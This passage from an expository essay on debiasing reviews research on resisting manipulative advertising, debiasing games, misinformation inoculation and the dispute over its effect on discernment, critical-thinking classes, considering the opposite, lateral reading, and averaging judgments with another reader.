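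Sagarin and his co-workers concluded that people resist a message when they see both that it is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that it could succeed with them. A general statement about manipulative advertisements can show a student that they are unfair but hardly that they could fool her, because she can agree that they fool people and still think only of others. Her own written answer showing that an advertisement fooled her is harder to attribute to someone else. It is also evidence of her own behaviour, which people tend to ignore when they judge their own bias.

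Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, applied the same idea to advertisements that falsely suggest a product is running out. Students who had seen that such advertisements had misled them found later ones more manipulative and less persuasive than did students who had only read how to recognise the trick. This is weaker evidence of discernment than the first study from 2002, because a person who now distrusted every advertisement would give the same answers.

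The method works only if the deception is indisputable. The stockbroker was really a model, so any student who believed in him was wrong. Nobody can prove in the same way that the word "extortionate" fooled the person reading about rents, since she may reply that the rents are extortionate.

### Practice with feedback

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, built the same kind of personal evidence into a computer game. The player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions based on little evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (testing and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already suspects) and the fundamental attribution error (attributing behaviour to personality when it is due to the situation). The player then learns how biased her own decisions were and practises on new problems.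 A comparison group watched a 30-minute video that explained the same biases, with examples and advice but no feedback.

In all, 243 people completed the training in the laboratory, and 196 of them took another test online eight weeks later. The table shows how far their bias scores fell from where they started, in standard deviations:

| | Game, straight after | Game, 8 weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, 8 weeks later |
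|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The video taught people more about bias than the game did. On a test of recognising and naming the three biases, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 and players' from 36 to 59. But the players then made fewer biased judgments, so being able to name a bias does not protect a person much from it. The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias it had not covered, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.65 after eight weeks.

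Everyone in this experiment received some training, so part of the improvement could come from taking similar tests repeatedly, though that would not explain why the game worked better than the video. The blind spot result needs more caution, because players who had just spent an hour learning how biased they were might rate their own bias closer to other people's without having changed.

### A test that nobody announced

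People may use such lessons only when something reminds them. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether students would use them without a reminder. A French business school offered the game to its graduate students, who signed up for sessions over 20 days. The students also had to solve a case about a motor racing team in one of their ordinary courses. Different staff ran the game and the course, and nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected. Because of the timetable, 182 students had played the game before they met the case and 108 had not.

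The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. A racing team can race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and take a sure loss. The story and the payoffs favour racing. A graph of past engine failures at different temperatures shows no obvious pattern. Only a student who compares it with a second graph, of races without failures, will see that the engine is almost sure to fail in that day's cold.

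Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. The article calls this a 29% reduction, but the two percentages give a reduction of 19%, the figure in the journal's abstract. The students were not randomly assigned, and the trained ones scored somewhat higher on a test of checking intuitive answers. The effect remained after adjusting for that score and for grades, and when comparing only students who played within a few days of the case.

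How long the effect lasts is less certain. Sellier and colleagues found no clear difference between students who had played up to 11 days before the case and those who had played six or seven weeks before. In the first group 56.8% raced, and in the second 63.2% did. But the second group had only 57 people, and the 9-point gap between them and the untrained students could be due to chance.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 for untrained students), but not reliably more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. They seem to have been less swayed by the case for racing, but no better at finding the evidence against it. Withdrawing was the right answer, so students who had only become more cautious would also have done better. Sellier and colleagues checked for this by asking students how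 confident they were. Trained students were less confident, but this did not account for their choices. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have been a better check.

### Inoculation, and the dispute about it

Psychological inoculation, named after the medical practice, exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation and explains how it works, so that they will resist stronger doses later. The best-known version is the *Bad News* game, released by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, which more than a million people have played. Players pose as spreaders of false news and win followers with six techniques, such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. In early trials, people rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing. They trusted the false headlines less afterwards, and the researchers took this as evidence that the game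 worked.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data with signal detection methods. It measured discernment as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In all but two of the data sets on *Bad News*, players had become more inclined to call any headline unreliable, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

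Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, describe four parallel trials by student teams in Canada, in which half of the 353 participants played *Bad News* and half played Tetris. *Bad News* players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, much as in earlier work, but their belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51, and their ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change.

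This kind of suspicion can do more harm than good, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose a reader believes 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, and a game lowers both figures by ten percentage points. If 5 of every 100 headlines she sees are false, she will believe 0.5 fewer false headlines and 9.5 fewer true ones per 100.

One of the two exceptions was a trial with 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may have been easier. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. But the half who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, so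 an easier second set doesn't explain the earlier result well. Each set also had only two true headlines, which is very few for measuring whether people can recognise true headlines.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why the game might fail. It trains people to spot false news but teaches them little about recognising true news, and some of its warning signs also appear in honest reporting. Reputable newspapers, for example, publish polarising stories. The two rent articles raise the same problem because both use emotional language, yet every fact in them is correct.

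Simchon, Zipori and colleagues replied in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025). They reanalysed 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found that inoculation consistently improved discernment without making people more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered eight studies. Van der Linden, one of the reply's authors, helped to create *Bad News*, and Higham and his co-workers have been developing a rival method.

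The two sides disagree less about discernment than they seem to. Seabrooke and colleagues list the effects of *Bad News* in earlier experiments, some of which added feedback exercises to the game. They give sizes for 15 effects on players' discernment, and 14 of these are improvements, but the median is only 0.09 standard deviations. People who played Tetris improved by 0.05 and 0.08 in two of the three experiments that give a figure for them. An effect that small would seldom show up in a trial with 150 people, but it could appear consistently when researchers pool tens of thousands. The two analyses do conflict on suspicion. The same list shows large increases in several early trials, while Simchon and colleagues find no increase overall. Simchon and colleagues included a wider range of experiments, including videos, which may explain part of the difference.

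Inductive learning has people sort true and false news, with feedback on each answer, instead of teaching them about manipulation. *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) compared it with the game *Bad News* and with no training among 282 Americans. The groups did not differ in discernment afterwards, so short training of either kind seems to do little to improve it.

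### A semester of arguments

Longer training has worked better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in a one-semester critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes at the same university. The teacher introduced each rule of reasoning with an easy case that nearly everyone agreed on. For example, the rule against inferring causes from correlations began with someone who blames chocolate for a pimple that appeared the next day. After students committed to a rule, they worked through harder cases for the rest of the semester, mixed with cases for other rules. When they broke a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

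The test gave students a set of facts and asked how much reason the facts gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). In one item, the facts were that Moldova passed an anti-crime law and crime fell by 3% over two years, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. Bishop and colleagues also included two sound arguments to see whether the class only made students harder to convince.

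| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Continuing because of money already spent | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 |
| Sound argument about a cause | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 4.24 |
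| Sound argument for a course of action | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.17 | 6.12 |

Trained students marked the bad arguments down by 1.6 to 4 points and the sound ones by only about 0.2, so nearly all of the change came from telling bad arguments from sound ones. They did not improve on a fifth rule, about runs of luck, because they already rarely broke it. Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions, and the trained ones still did better on the other four rules. However, only 28 of the 94 had taken the class, and by then they were slightly harder to convince with one of the sound arguments (5.57 against 6.27).

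Students chose their own classes, a single question tested each rule, and one of the researchers taught the class. The students also had no stake in Moldovan crime. A reader who supports rent caps might learn to object when landlords say that construction fell after a cap, yet still accept tenants' claim that evictions fell after one. The class may improve her skill without reducing the leniency towards welcome conclusions that Keller and colleagues found.

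### Considering the opposite

Readers can reduce the double standard by imagining that a study had found the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the 1979 experiment with two invented studies of the death penalty. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. This had no effect, and participants still rated the study that supported their view as the better one. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have made the same judgment if the same study had produced the opposite result. These participants rated the two studies much more evenly.

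People following the first instruction fall back on introspection, while those following the second have a comparison to make. The reader in the rent example can ask whether she would accept the word "extortionate" if the landlords had used it. If she would object, she is applying two standards, whether or not she feels biased.

Morewedge and colleagues list the technique among the training methods that hold some promise, and their game and video both taught versions of it. It helps a reader apply the same threshold to both sides but doesn't necessarily improve her discernment, since someone who can't see the flaw in a study will miss it whichever way the result points. Swapping the sides also wouldn't reveal that the tenants' article left out the drop in new building, so she would have to look elsewhere to find that out.

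### Leaving the page

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. One task was to compare an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and examined its layout, references and official-looking name. The fact-checkers glanced at an unfamiliar site, then opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. The historians were divided, and most of the students preferred the breakaway group.

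General suspicion would not have helped in this task, because a person who distrusted both sites equally could not have said which deserved more trust. The fact-checkers' success therefore shows discernment. They also spent less time on the pages than the others did. The historians read closely for a living, but close reading gave them only what each organisation had chosen to show.

Students can learn lateral reading. In 2022, Wineburg and colleagues published a trial of 499 American high school students in their ordinary government classes. Those who had six lessons on lateral reading improved more at judging online sources than those who had the usual lessons.

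Searching online helps readers judge a story only if the search finds good sources. In 2024 Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported five experiments in which people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Someone who types in a false headline may get other pages that repeat it. Fact-checkers instead look up the organisation behind an article and choose carefully among the results.

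Lateral reading also works best when a source hides its interests. The tenants' group signed its article, so the person reading about rent already knows who wrote it. She would learn more by looking up what happened to construction and evictions in cities that introduced a rent cap.

### Alertness and outside checks

A reader who has learned to watch for false authorities or to consider the opposite still has to decide when to use the lesson. She is likely to use it on the landlords' article, which annoys her, and forget it when she reads the tenants' article, which doesn't. That may be why warnings failed in the writing assistant experiments, where most people found the biased suggestions reasonable. Highlighting slanted words avoids this problem while the highlights are there, because the reader doesn't have to notice the slant herself. The business students are the best evidence that people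 can also be alert to bias without prompting, though most of them still chose to race.

Another reader doesn't need to be any cleverer than she is. Reader A in the first example had equal skill on both articles but a different threshold for each. Suppose that a second reader has the same skill and the opposite sympathies, and that each scores how far every sentence falls above or below her own threshold for slant. If they combine these scores, the sentences flagged in each article, out of ten slanted and ten fair, would be:

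| | Tenants' article: slanted, fair | Landlords' article: slanted, fair |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 5, 1 | 9, 5 |
| Giving the other reader's score one-fifth of the weight | 6, 1 | 9, 4 |
| Giving both scores equal weight | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |

When two readers with equal and opposite leanings average their ratings of an argument, the leanings cancel out, and the average is more accurate than either reader's rating alone. The gain in accuracy depends on the readers making different mistakes, so it would be smaller for real pairs, who share some mistakes, but their opposite leanings would still cancel out. Averaging with a friend on the same side would not reduce a reader's tendency to judge that side's arguments less strictly.

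The middle row is closer to what people do, judging by the weight they gave to advice in the study by Scopelliti and colleagues. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) found in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* that a few minutes' training in averaging one's own answer with the adviser's led people to give advice more weight. People could learn the rule by reading about it or by watching someone else use it, and both worked better than practice alone. Doing both led people to use advice even more, but it further improved their accuracy only when the researchers had calculated the advice so that averaging would help.

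The easiest outside check is a record of one's earlier opinion, which is what exposed the memory errors of the students who read about spanking. Before she opens the tenants' article, the rent reader could write down that she is 90% sure caps reduce evictions and has no opinion on a tax on empty flats. The note won't show whether a later change is justified. But if she is arguing for the tax by Friday, she will know that she started after reading the article, and she can go back and see what reasons it gave.
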